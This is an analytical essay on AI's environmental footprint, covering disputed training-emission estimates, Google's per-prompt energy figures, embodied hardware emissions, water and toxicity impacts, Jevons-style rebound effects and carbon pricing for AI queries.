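### The dispute over 284 tonnes

Patterson and colleagues have a stronger case when they criticize exaggerated estimates. In the best-known example, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum at the University of Massachusetts estimated in 2019 the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries thousands of model designs to find a good one. A Google team had used this search to produce the Evolved Transformer but had not published the search's energy use. Strubell and colleagues estimated 284 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car. Patterson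 and colleagues, who had access to Google's records, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less.

They trace the gap to two causes. Google's team had run the search on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best designs, but Strubell and colleagues assumed full-size training for every candidate, which made their estimate of the computation 18.7 times too high. Strubell and colleagues also assumed older graphics chips in an average data centre on an average grid, which accounts for a further factor of about five.

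Only the first of these is a plain misreading, and Patterson and colleagues concede that the original paper described the method "subtly". Correcting it alone lowers the estimate from 284 tonnes to about 15, roughly what the search would have emitted on the equipment Strubell and colleagues assumed, which was similar to what many university researchers used. The further drop to 3.2 tonnes comes from Google's better chips and data centres.

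Later writers made the error much worse by treating the 284 tonnes estimated for the one-time search as the emissions from training the model. Training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer took 120 chip-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms, about 120,000 times less. The search used 7.5 MWh, and Google saved 15 times that much energy by training a single large model, Meena, with the resulting design.

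All of this comes from Google, although Strubell made suggestions on an earlier, longer version of the analysis that Patterson and colleagues released in 2021. The correction invalidates an estimate that over a thousand papers had cited, but it doesn't show how many searches and training runs the industry would later carry out. It therefore removes a bad argument that total impact will rise, but it isn't evidence that the total will fall. It also supports Green AI's request for disclosure, because Strubell and colleagues would not have had to guess if Google had published the energy figure.

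### Google's figure for one prompt

Google has since published a figure for inference, which the 2022 forecast left out. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Patterson co-wrote, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06 Wh, spare machines kept ready for busy moments 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead 0.02 Wh.

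Elsworth and colleagues' estimate of the energy used per Gemini text prompt is more complete than most outside estimates. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. The estimate leaves out training, data storage, networks outside Google and the user's own phone or laptop, as well as generated images and video. Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that the paper never precisely defines a "prompt".

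Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026) report in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, from 7.91 Wh in May 2024 to 0.24 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. After such an improvement, total energy use falls unless the number of prompts grows more than 33-fold, and few services grow that fast in a year. If the median prompt represented all of Google's AI work, the optimists would have a very strong case.

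A fall in Google's median energy per prompt does not imply a similar fall in total electricity use, partly because of how Google calculates the median. Google takes the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models from lowest to highest, and uses the average of the model that handles the middle prompt. Suppose a service has a light model that uses 0.24 Wh per prompt and a heavy one that uses 5 Wh. Raising the light model's share of prompts from 49% to 51% lowers the median 21-fold, from 5 Wh to 0.24 Wh, but cuts total electricity use by less than 4% if the number of prompts stays the same.

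Nothing suggests that Google's improvement is an artefact of this kind, and the company lists many technical changes. But the example shows that the median can move very differently from the total. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median so that a few energy-intensive prompts would not distort their estimate of typical use, but a total has to include those prompts. The paper gives neither the mean nor the number of prompts, so readers cannot calculate the total.

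The carbon figure also depends on how it is calculated. Google reports 0.03 grams per prompt, using a "market-based" carbon intensity that gives the company credit for clean electricity it buys. That intensity was 94 grams per kWh in 2024, while the "location-based" intensity, which reflects the grids that the data centres draw on, was 345. Using the location-based intensity raises the estimate to about 0.09 grams per prompt, three times as much. The gap can be far larger. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, Meta's Llama 3.3 model caused 11,390 tonnes on a location basis and effectively none on a market basis.

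Google had not updated the measurement by mid-2026. Its *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* repeats the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025 and calls it a "point-in-time analysis" that may change with new models and new user habits.

Google's company-wide electricity demand grew by 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, although these totals include everything the company does, from search to video. Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that operational emissions still fell by 2% in 2025, on the market-based measure, because the company bought clean energy. This supports the optimists' case. But supply-chain emissions grew by 25%, and Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that total emissions rose by 18%, the company's largest increase on record, mainly because of the manufacture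 of AI hardware. Patterson and colleagues had left manufacturing out of their forecast, though they already suspected that it was a bigger climate problem than running the machines.

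## What efficiency measures leave out

Making AI hardware caused a rise in Google's emissions in 2025 that tracking only the emissions from its electricity would have missed. Wright and colleagues argue that efficiency measures leave out several environmental impacts of this kind, so these measures can mislead even if use of machine learning doesn't grow. They made the argument in 2023 and published a shorter version in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2025. They also argue that efficiency encourages more use, but the points below don't depend on that.

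### Fewer operations can use more energy

Developers often judge a model's efficiency by its number of parameters or its training time. Wright and colleagues compared both with energy use in EC-NAS, a benchmark that records the training time and energy use of 423,624 convolutional networks, which are used mostly for images. Networks of the same size differed widely in training time and energy use, and networks with the same training time also differed in energy use. This is partly because some design choices, such as shortcuts that carry data past a layer, add computation without adding parameters.

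This is evidence against measuring efficiency by parameters or training time, both of which Green AI had already rejected. It is weaker evidence against floating-point operations (FPO), because operation counts were not compared with energy use.

The case against FPO depends more on how chips work. Pruning a network means setting its least important numbers to zero so that software can skip those multiplications. But chips work best on solid blocks of numbers, and the software must keep track of where the remaining numbers are. The pruned network can therefore use more energy than the original, even though it performs fewer operations.

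Memory traffic can have the same effect. Suppose a program performs a million operations and makes 100 fetches from main memory, each using 6,000 times as much energy as an operation. If one operation uses one unit of energy, the program uses 1.6 million units. A redesigned version that performs half as many operations but makes 300 fetches uses 2.3 million units, or 44% more energy.

Energy can also fall while the number of operations stays the same. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy cost of running language models, collects measurements for models with about 65 billion parameters. These models use about 3.5 joules per token in a standard set-up and about 1.2 when developers store the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. The measurements come from different tests, so the comparison is approximate.

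An FPO count also leaves out idle time. In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) assume that Nvidia's A100, a GPU widely used for AI training, draws 400 watts when busy and 85 when idle. At those rates, a card that is busy half the time uses 21% more electricity per operation than one that is always busy.

### The same electricity can cause different emissions

A model that takes less energy to train can still emit more carbon. Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce figures for two language models of almost the same size, OPT and BLOOM. Training OPT took 324 MWh and emitted about 70 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Training BLOOM took 433 MWh but emitted about 25 tonnes, because its developers used lower-carbon French electricity.

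Carbon intensity also changes by the hour with demand and the supply of wind and solar power. Wright and colleagues plotted it for Denmark, London and Edinburgh from 2019 to 2023. The averages were very different, but all three places had wide swings and sharp peaks. The researchers also estimated the emissions from training the EC-NAS networks in Denmark, which depended heavily on when training started. A published yearly average for Denmark differed starkly from the average they calculated from real-time data.

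Developers can train models when and where electricity is clean. Doing the same for inference is harder because chatbot users expect an answer at once and privacy rules may limit where their data can go.

### Spending compute in development to save it later

Many methods that developers call efficient save energy at one stage of a model's life but use more at another. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model uses less energy to run, but someone has to train the large one first. Neural architecture search can likewise use a lot of compute in development to find a design that needs little compute to run.

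Whether the trade pays depends on how much people use the model:

Break-even number of requests = extra energy in development ÷ energy saved per request

Suppose a company uses 50 MWh to distill a model and cuts the energy per request from 0.5 Wh to 0.2 Wh. At a saving of 0.3 Wh per request, the model must serve about 167 million requests to make up for the energy used in distillation.

| Requests a day | Time to break even |
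|---|---|
| 10 million | 17 days |
| 1 million | 167 days |
| 10,000 | 46 years |

If the company replaces the model after six months, the middle service saves about 5 MWh overall and the smallest one wastes nearly all of the 50 MWh. If the company also had to spend 500 MWh training the large model just for this purpose, it would need 1.8 billion requests to break even, or five years at a million requests a day.

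The break-even point for carbon can be very different. If the company distils the model on electricity that emits 50 grams per kWh and serves it on electricity that emits 400, the savings offset the emissions from distillation after 21 million requests, compared with 1.3 billion if it distils at 400 and serves at 50.

Developing an efficient design can save more energy than it uses. Google saved many times the energy used in its Evolved Transformer search by training a single large model with the resulting design. But outsiders can make this comparison only if developers publish how much energy development used. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which examines the Moshi model, recommends reporting the footprint of whole research projects, broken down by stage. For open models, the footprint should also include the versions that other people build from them, according to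 *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026).

### Emissions from making the hardware

Wright and colleagues cited an estimate that embodied emissions, which come from manufacturing the hardware, made up 22% of BLOOM's training footprint. That estimate used a placeholder value for the GPUs because manufacturers had published almost nothing about the emissions from making them. Researchers now have much better data.

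Falk and colleagues ground up an A100's components, dissolved them in acid and measured the metals. They estimated the card's emissions from mining to disposal at 141 kg of CO2-equivalent, close to the old placeholder of 150 kg. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used Google's internal data on five versions of its AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). *AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) added a newer TPU, Ironwood.

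| Case | Electricity | Embodied share of emissions |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM training, GPUs only (Falk and colleagues) | French grid | 13% |
| GPT-4 training, GPUs only (Falk and colleagues) | Iowa grid | 3% |
| Trillium, a 2024 TPU (Schneider and colleagues) | Local grids | 11% |
| Trillium | After credit for clean-power purchases | 24% |
| Ironwood (Huang and Patterson) | Local grids | 8% |
| Ironwood | After credit for clean-power purchases | 23% |

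The embodied share depends mostly on how clean the electricity is. BLOOM and GPT-4 have very different shares in this table, even though the calculation assumes the same card and three-year life for both. Schneider and colleagues find that manufacturing and construction would cause about 60% of Trillium's emissions if clean sources supplied 90% of the electricity for Google's data centres hour by hour. A high embodied share can therefore result from clean electricity rather than wasteful manufacturing, and a low one can result from a dirty grid.

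Hardware looks more important in company accounts than in life-cycle figures, because companies record its manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase. One Trillium chip, with its share of the host computer and building, has embodied emissions of 692 kg. Electricity adds about 357 kg a year after credit for clean-power purchases. Embodied emissions are therefore 24% of the total over six years, but 66% of what the company reports for the first year. The life-cycle figure is better for comparing machines, while the first-year figure is closer to the emissions that have already entered the atmosphere while a company is expanding.

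Emissions from manufacturing each graphics card are rising, too. In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) modelled 174 Nvidia workstation cards and found that emissions per card rose from about 50 kg in 2013 to about 200 kg for recent models, mainly because of larger memory. Their figure for the H100, the successor to the A100, is 225 kg, while Nvidia's is 164 kg. The French environment agency ADEME gives 60 to 150 kg for the cards covered in its *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*.

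Newer cards do far more work, but whether embodied emissions per operation fall depends partly on how engineers assemble the chips. Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, modelled a GPU with twice the compute units and memory. Placing the parts side by side raised embodied emissions by 141%, or about 20% per unit of compute. Stacking them raised total embodied emissions by 89%, but lowered emissions per unit of compute by about 5%.

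### When a more efficient chip is worth making

Replacing an old chip with a more efficient one saves electricity but adds manufacturing emissions. The data from Schneider and colleagues are detailed enough to estimate when the new chip pays back. For each 10¹⁸ FPO, Trillium uses 0.86 kWh and the TPU v5e, introduced a year earlier, uses 2.16. Making and transporting one Trillium chip with its share of the host computer emits 583 kg. At the rate at which Google's chips actually work, the payback times are:

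| Carbon intensity of the electricity | Time to repay the manufacturing emissions |
|---|---|
| 366 g/kWh (Google's local grids, 2023) | 5 months |
| 135 g/kWh (after credit for clean-power purchases) | 13 months |
| 31 g/kWh (regions where clean power covers over 90% of use, hour by hour) | 4 years 9 months |

Replacing chips early cuts emissions quickly on an average grid, but a company running on very clean electricity would raise its emissions by replacing them every three years. The saving also depends on the new chip taking over work the old one would have done. If the company keeps both running to do more work, there is no saving to offset the emissions from making the new chip.

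Chip lifetimes are uncertain. Schneider and colleagues assume six years, while Falk and colleagues assume three, with a range of one to four. Keeping a card busy spreads its manufacturing impact over more work, but the heat can wear it out sooner. Old cards can sometimes be reused. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a 70-billion-parameter language model on second-hand GPUs, which adds no manufacturing emissions.

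### Metals, water and waste

Carbon measurements leave out much of the damage from manufacturing hardware. Falk and colleagues calculated 16 kinds of environmental impact for GPT-4's training, relying on an unofficial estimate of 57 million GPU-hours. Running the GPUs caused 97% of the climate impact, but manufacturing them caused 94% of the cancer-related toxicity, 81% of the nutrient pollution in fresh water and 71% of the depletion of minerals and metals. Most of the toxicity came from the heatsink, which draws heat away from the chip and is 98% copper by weight. Using cleaner electricity in the data centre does almost nothing to reduce the damage from mining that copper.

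Saving electricity does reduce water use. Falk and colleagues attribute 86% of the water impact of GPT-4's training to running the GPUs. However, the water used per kWh varies widely. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) assumes 0.30 litres per kWh at Microsoft's data centres and another 3.14 at the power plants that supply them. For DeepSeek, it uses Chinese national averages of 1.20 and 6.02 litres, so the same amount of electricity uses about twice as much water. By these figures, a Microsoft total that covered only its own sites would leave out about nine-tenths of the water.

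Rottenberg and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres consumed about 560 billion litres of water in 2023, with a projected 1,200 billion in 2030. A global total cannot show whether a data centre draws on a plentiful river or competes with homes and farms for water during a drought.

Evidence on electronic waste is the weakest. In some places, people burn discarded electronics in the open or soak them in acid to recover the metals. This damages their health and pollutes land and water. Falk and colleagues could model only legal disposal, so they probably underestimate the harm. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much machine learning contributes to the damage from mining and waste. They are right that efficiency measures omit these impacts, but that doesn't show the impacts are large.

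### Whether better measures would be enough

A defender of efficiency can accept most of these points and ask for better measures. Developers could measure electricity directly, use hourly carbon intensity, and include the impact of developing models as well as using them. Wright and colleagues themselves recommend measuring energy and emissions.

Some of these measures already exist. Schneider and colleagues propose "compute carbon intensity", the grams of CO2-equivalent per FPO, counting electricity, manufacturing, data centre construction and disposal. On this measure, Google's TPUs improved threefold between the 2020 model and Trillium. Huang and Patterson report that Ironwood is 3.7 times better than its predecessor. The efficiency gains therefore remain when the hardware is included, at least for carbon.

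Wright and colleagues' first two objections apply mostly to narrow measures, so a developer who measures emissions over a model's whole life has largely answered them. The hardware objection is harder to answer, for three reasons.

A single carbon figure can combine largely unrelated changes. Huang and Patterson report that Trillium's compute carbon intensity fell by 20% between October 2024 and January 2026, from about 156 grams per 10¹⁸ FPO to 125, and describe the fleet as running more efficiently. But the earlier figure used Google's 2023 carbon intensity of 135 grams per kWh, and the later one used the 2024 value of 94. Applying 94 grams to the earlier measurement gives about 120, so cleaner purchased electricity could explain the whole improvement. The measure also doesn't reflect better algorithms. If every job needed 10% fewer operations, emissions would fall but emissions per operation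 would stay about the same.

Reducing one impact can also increase others. Replacing a TPU v5e with a Trillium on a grid of average carbon intensity cuts carbon emissions, but it requires more copper and chip manufacturing and eventually creates more waste. Measuring all 16 impacts would show this trade-off, but someone would still have to decide how much added toxicity to accept for each tonne of CO2 avoided.

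The embodied footprint per result falls whenever a machine produces more results, even though the emissions from making the machine stay the same. If making a machine emits 700 kg and it answers a billion requests, each request accounts for 0.0007 grams. If it answers two billion, the figure halves. Manufacturing emissions fall only if companies buy fewer machines. Nvidia's sales of AI cards rose from about 200,000 in the first quarter of 2022 to more than a million a quarter by the end of 2024. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the cards sold in the year to September 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, with a range of 430,000 to 1,074,000.

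## The argument that efficiency feeds growth

Between early 2022 and the end of 2024, Nvidia's quarterly sales of AI cards grew several-fold, although newer cards did more work per unit of electricity. Some critics think efficiency helped cause this growth by making computing cheaper, which led people to use more of it. The English economist William Stanley Jevons made the same argument about coal roughly 160 years ago.

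### Jevons and coal

Jevons wrote *The Coal Question* (1865) when many people feared Britain would run short of cheap coal. Others expected better engines and furnaces to make the supply last longer. Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically would reduce consumption.

Jevons explained this by treating an industry's coal use as the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns, much like the emissions equation for machine learning. If iron makers learn to smelt with less coal, their profits rise and attract new investment. The price of iron falls, customers buy more, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the better design saved. Even when this doesn't happen within one industry, he argued, its progress stimulates others that burn coal.

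His main example was Scottish iron. The industry cut its coal use per ton of iron to less than a third, yet its total coal use rose tenfold, so output must have grown more than 30-fold. Efficiency and total coal use rose together, but nobody can calculate the rebound from these figures without also knowing how much iron Scotland would have made with the old furnaces.

Jevons applied his paradox to industry, where cheaper power makes new uses profitable, but not to households. They burned about a third of the country's coal, and he thought that if families gave up some comfort and burned less, most of the coal saved would remain for later generations.

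Later economists have doubted that the effect is as strong as Jevons believed. John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated" in 1936, according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). Modern estimates for whole economies vary widely. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* cites a model of Spain in which a 5% efficiency improvement led to a long-run rebound of 87%, which falls short of backfire.

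### Kinds of rebound in AI

Luccioni and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. They consider extra use of AI itself as well as effects on other products and people's habits. Their main categories are below, with one example of each.

| Kind | How it works | AI example | Evidence for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (economic) | A product gets cheaper, so people use more of it | Chips become more efficient and companies buy more | Sales are measured, their cause is not |
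| Indirect (economic) | Efficiency in one product increases use of another | People replace phones to get AI features | Plausible |
| Economy-wide | A technology changes production in many industries | AI companies' power contracts help to finance wind and solar farms | Contracts are measured, the extra building is plausible |
| Substitution (material) | A digital product replaces a physical one | Generated images replace drawn ones | Emissions per image are estimated, the overall effect is unknown |
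| Scale (material) | Producing more lowers the impact of each unit | One GPU handles many requests at once for little extra cost | Measured on chips, not for the total |
| Induction (behavioural) | Easier consumption leads to more of it | AI chooses advertisements that prompt extra purchases | Plausible |
| Time (behavioural) | People spend the time they save on something else | A household robot frees an afternoon for a shopping trip | Plausible |

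The direct effect is closest to Jevons's argument, and Luccioni and colleagues support it with a sales figure but give the wrong years. They report that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, despite efficiency improvements. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023* (2024), the analyst firm TechInsights found that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, 42% more than in 2022.

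Even with the dates corrected, the figure shows growth but not its cause. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and companies might have rushed to buy GPUs in 2023 even if the chips had been no more efficient. Nvidia's revenue grew by 126% that year, three times as fast as its GPU shipments. That revenue includes other products, but the comparison provides no evidence that falling chip prices attracted buyers. Buyers may still have paid less per calculation, which is the price that matters for the rebound effect.

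Some of the other examples are weaker evidence of harm than they seem. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google accounted for almost 30% of the renewable power contracts that companies signed worldwide in 2020. If those contracts led to more wind and solar farms, this economy-wide effect reduced emissions. For time savings, the best measurement that Luccioni and colleagues cite is Google's estimate that its Maps navigation cuts emissions by an average of 3.4%. They also cite research suggesting that automation at home and at work increases resource use, and conclude that broad claims are hard to make.

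Replacing human writers with AI may not reduce total emissions if people produce more text. One study found that an AI system emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2-equivalent per page than a human writer, but it did not account for rebound, the increase in use that efficiency can cause. At the lower figure, the saving would disappear if AI led people to produce 130 times as many pages.

### How efficiency can prolong consumption

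*The Coal Question* also explains how efficiency can keep a resource-intensive method in use. In Jevons's account, Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to use. Over less than a century, later engineers raised the work obtained from a bushel of coal ten- to fifteen-fold, and the steam engine spread to mines, waterworks and factories. Jevons expected further inventions to keep coal consumption growing until the seams ran out.

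The same argument about AI has four steps:

1. High cost is a brake. Companies won't use a large model for a job that is worth less than the model costs to run.
2. Each saving releases the brake a little, and more jobs become worth doing.
3. The resource-hungry method stays affordable for longer, so users have less reason to switch to a lighter one.
4. Firms and users come to depend on it, which makes a later switch harder.

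Some evidence supports the first two steps. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a language model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold a year. It names bulk document processing, real-time translation and continuous code generation as uses that higher prices had ruled out. It also states that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, so total energy use rises. That would be backfire if energy per token fell as fast as cost, but the paper supports the claim with a comparison to Watt's steam engine, not a measurement of demand.

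Wright and colleagues imagine a researcher who improves a model so that it trains on one GPU instead of two and in half the time. Suppose each run used to take ten hours and the researcher had planned 20 runs.

| Plan | GPU-hours per run | Runs | Total GPU-hours | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 | 20 | 400 | |
| Faster model, same plan | 5 | 20 | 100 | 0% |
| Faster model, more experiments | 5 | 60 | 300 | 67% |
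| Faster model, many more experiments | 5 | 100 | 500 | 133% (backfire) |

The researcher uses more compute than before only if they run more than 80 experiments. Wright and colleagues call their example "plausible" and expect many practitioners to recognise it, but they don't report how often researchers behave this way. The extra experiments may also produce a better model, a benefit that GPU-hours don't measure.

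The third step can raise energy use even if the number of results stays the same. Suppose a company pays $1,500 a month for a large model to sort customer emails but has a budget of $1,000, so it plans to switch to a small program that does the job with 1% of the electricity. The provider of the large model then halves its electricity use and its price, and the company stays because $750 a month fits its budget. Measured by electricity per email, efficiency has doubled, but each email takes 50 times as much electricity as it would have if the company had switched.

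For the fourth step, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) distinguishes path dependency, where an earlier choice makes alternatives more expensive, from lock-in, where it effectively rules them out. Data centres and supply chains are costly to replace once companies have built them. Industry standards, university courses and research priorities also adapt to the dominant kind of model, which leaves less room for approaches that need less compute.

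Efficiency can add to this dependence. Luccioni and colleagues point out that the largest hardware savings usually require chips designed for a particular kind of calculation, such as those used by one family of AI models. A company that buys such chips saves electricity but also has a reason to keep using the models they suit.

Companies in other industries can use AI to prolong consumption of their products. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* argues that digital technology lowers the cost of extracting oil and gas, which can increase demand and slow the move away from them. An expert interviewed by Schön and colleagues feared that AI would let oil companies "remain competitive for longer", and compared it with fracking, which opened up reserves previously out of reach. Microsoft employees estimated that a deal with Exxon Mobil that aimed to raise output by 50,000 barrels a day could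 add emissions well above Microsoft's carbon removal target for the year. But *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of research on AI's environmental effects, found no study that explicitly assessed whether AI reinforces such industries.

The best evidence that efficiency leads to new uses of AI comes from Meta, which runs AI at scale. Schön and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Meta's researchers reported that the company's total electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, partly because the gains encouraged "additional novel AI use cases". The researchers could see why their colleagues started new projects, so their explanation is somewhat credible, but it doesn't show how much of the growth would have happened anyway.

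### Whether reasoning models have a ceiling

Wiesner and colleagues argue that reasoning models make rebound a much bigger problem. Direct rebound requires an efficiency improvement and elastic demand, meaning demand that grows when the price falls. They think demand was only weakly elastic for most of computing's history because people eventually had enough of each new service. Reasoning models can always use more compute to work through a problem for longer, so any saving can go into more reasoning. Even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times, they expect companies would reinvest the gains. Electricity use would then stay level only if models did 10,000 times as much work, which would take more than eight years if the work tripled every year.

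Their argument has three premises.

Wiesner and colleagues contrast reasoning models with older services, for which they say demand levelled off. This is plausible for single services, because a person can watch only so many hours of video in a day. For computing as a whole, they cite the nearly flat electricity use of 2010 to 2018, but demand grew quickly in those years and efficiency gains almost offset the effect on electricity use. This weakens their contrast, but it gives little reason to hope that demand for AI will level off by itself.

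Human attention limits the use of reasoning models less than that of other models, because a reasoning model can spend hours on one answer and software can send requests with nobody watching. Their use still has limits, because extra reasoning takes a lot of energy and doesn't always help. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared 44 configurations of models with their reasoning mode on and off. Switching it on raised energy use about 3.7-fold, while the gain in ability depended heavily on the model family. Letting models write longer answers often recovered more ability, but used up to 6.1 times the energy, and later tokens in an answer each took two to five times as much energy.

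These results support a narrower claim than Wiesner and colleagues' phrase "virtually unbounded demand". Reasoning models can use far more compute than earlier ones, but a company has little reason to pay six times as much for an answer that was already good enough. Cost still limits demand, though less each time the price falls. How much of their savings companies have put into longer reasoning has to be measured separately.

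The largest data centres have little overhead left to cut in cooling and power supply, but chips are much further from their limits. Chip progress has slowed, yet Google's Ironwood still emits 3.7 times less per operation than its predecessor. *Photons = Tokens* estimates that current AI hardware is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than physics allows, although this theoretical limit gives little idea of what engineers can build at a reasonable cost.

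The third premise also fits poorly with the rest of the argument. If efficiency feeds growth by making compute cheaper, an end to efficiency gains would remove one cause of growth. Total electricity use could still rise as companies spent more money, but every additional answer would cost as much as the last. Wiesner and colleagues can respond that software will keep getting cheaper to run after hardware stops improving. Savings would then continue, and the argument for limits would depend on companies reinvesting them.

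### Measuring rebound in AI

Optimists object that critics of efficiency assert rebound more often than they measure it, and the literature largely supports this objection. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* found that 31% of studies of AI's systemic effects address rebound, but this figure reflects interest in the subject rather than results. Schön and colleagues call rebound one of the most empirically supported mechanisms and cite 14 works, but in two of these, Luccioni and colleagues and Wright and colleagues call backfire or their own AI example only "plausible".

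Wright and colleagues write that several large companies have documented rebound. One of their two sources is the paper by Patterson and colleagues that predicted a plateau. That paper found that machine learning's share of Google's electricity use held steady while the total grew, but it did not estimate how much electricity Google would have used without the efficiency gains. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* notes that efficiency and total electricity use are both rising and calls the pattern "consistent with" rebound. The pattern also fits Koomey and Masanet's view that demand is growing because the technology is new.

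The recorded totals for 2010 to 2018 cannot establish how much efficiency gains contributed to the growth in computing, because they fit two opposite assumptions exactly. If computing would have grown 6.5-fold without any efficiency gains, data centres would have needed about 1,260 TWh in 2018 instead of 205, and rebound was zero. If computing would not have grown at all without those gains, data centres would have needed 194 TWh, the same as in 2010, and rebound was about 107%.

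Economists try to narrow this range by estimating how strongly use responds to price. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) found no such estimate for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI models, and the closest studies, which cover rented cloud computers, reach opposite conclusions.

Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, take a different approach and put the burden of proof on the companies that want to expand. They propose five tests for any claim that efficiency makes data centres sustainable:

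- **Metric:** does the claim concern the total, or only a ratio such as energy per query?
- **Boundary:** does it include hardware, water, waste and effects on local communities?
- **Reinvestment:** what did the company do with the savings?
- **Burden shifting:** did the impact move elsewhere, for example from training to inference?
- **Governance:** does anything binding turn the savings into a lower total?

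Gujral and colleagues applied the tests to sustainability reports from Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre operator Equinix, and found that none described a limit on total demand. The companies acknowledged growth and emphasised efficiency and clean-energy purchases. This is a fair criticism of a company that presents lower energy per query as proof of sustainability, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth. The governance test also builds in part of what is in dispute, because a company whose total demand fell through efficiency alone could fail it for having no binding rule.

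Gujral and colleagues strengthen the case for rebound by noting that companies are building AI into search engines and office software despite uneven evidence that users want it. When AI answers become cheap enough to give away, a search company can make them the default. Ordinary searches then use more energy, even though no user has responded to a lower price. Studies of customers' reactions to prices would miss this kind of rebound.

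The evidence critics need depends on which claim they are making. To show that efficiency has not been sufficient, they need only show that total impact has risen, whatever the cause. To show that efficiency feeds growth, they need to compare actual use with what it would have been without the efficiency gain. To show that efficiency prolongs the use of compute-intensive methods, they need cases in which users were about to drop such a method but kept it because it became more efficient.

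Researchers could test these claims by comparing services that became cheaper at different times. If efficiency drives demand, use should grow faster after each efficiency gain, whereas if novelty drives it, use should grow at similar rates in services with and without a recent gain. Luccioni and colleagues ask companies to disclose which models they deploy, in which sectors and for what purposes. To measure rebound, outsiders would also need records showing whether managers, after a more efficient model freed chips, ordered fewer new ones, left some idle or assigned them to a new product.

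## The case for pricing or capping the total

Nobody has measured how much of AI's growth comes from efficiency, but two groups of writers think governments can act without knowing this. Economists would charge companies for the harm their emissions cause and accept the resulting total. Advocates of sufficiency, the view that people should limit consumption to what they need, would first decide on an acceptable total and then keep AI use within it.

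### A tax equal to the damage

A data-centre operator pays for its electricity but often pays little for the harm that the resulting emissions do to others. Economists call this unpaid cost an externality. The classic remedy is a tax equal to the damage, known as a Pigouvian tax after the English economist Arthur Pigou. If a tonne of CO2 does $85 of damage, the emitter pays $85 a tonne. Companies then cut emissions wherever that costs them less than $85 a tonne and pay the tax on the rest.

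Governments can set the rate in two ways. One is to estimate the damage from an extra tonne of emissions, known as the social cost of carbon. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) used $39 a tonne in its work on AI, according to Modern Power Systems' *AI's economic gains outweigh carbon cost, says the IMF*. The other is to work out what price would meet a climate target. IMF economists Hebous and Vernon-Lin (2024) write in *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* that limiting warming to 2 degrees would take measures equivalent to a price of $85 a tonne by 2030. The second method derives the price from a limit that governments have already chosen, so it works partly like a cap.

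The effect of such prices on one query can be estimated from Google's median Gemini text prompt, which Elsworth and colleagues measured at 0.24 Wh. At the world's average carbon intensity in 2025, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts at 435 grams of CO2 per kWh, the query emits 0.104 grams. Suppose the query uses 500 tokens and the provider charges 0.1 cents for it, or $2 per million tokens.

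| Carbon price per tonne | Tax per query | Tax per million queries | Share of the 0.1-cent price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39 | 0.0004 cents | $4.07 | 0.4% |
| $85 | 0.0009 cents | $8.87 | 0.9% |
| $850 | 0.0089 cents | $88.74 | 8.9% |

A carbon tax of $85 a tonne would come to about 0.02 cents for a deep problem-solving request, which uses 5.464 Wh in Garland and Heneghan's model. This calculation leaves out training and hardware, but few customers would change their habits over sums this small.

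The operator would notice the tax much more. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity for the median query costs 0.0024 cents, and a carbon price of $85 adds 37% to that. The tax would therefore mainly push operators towards cleaner electricity and better chips, with little effect on the number of queries.

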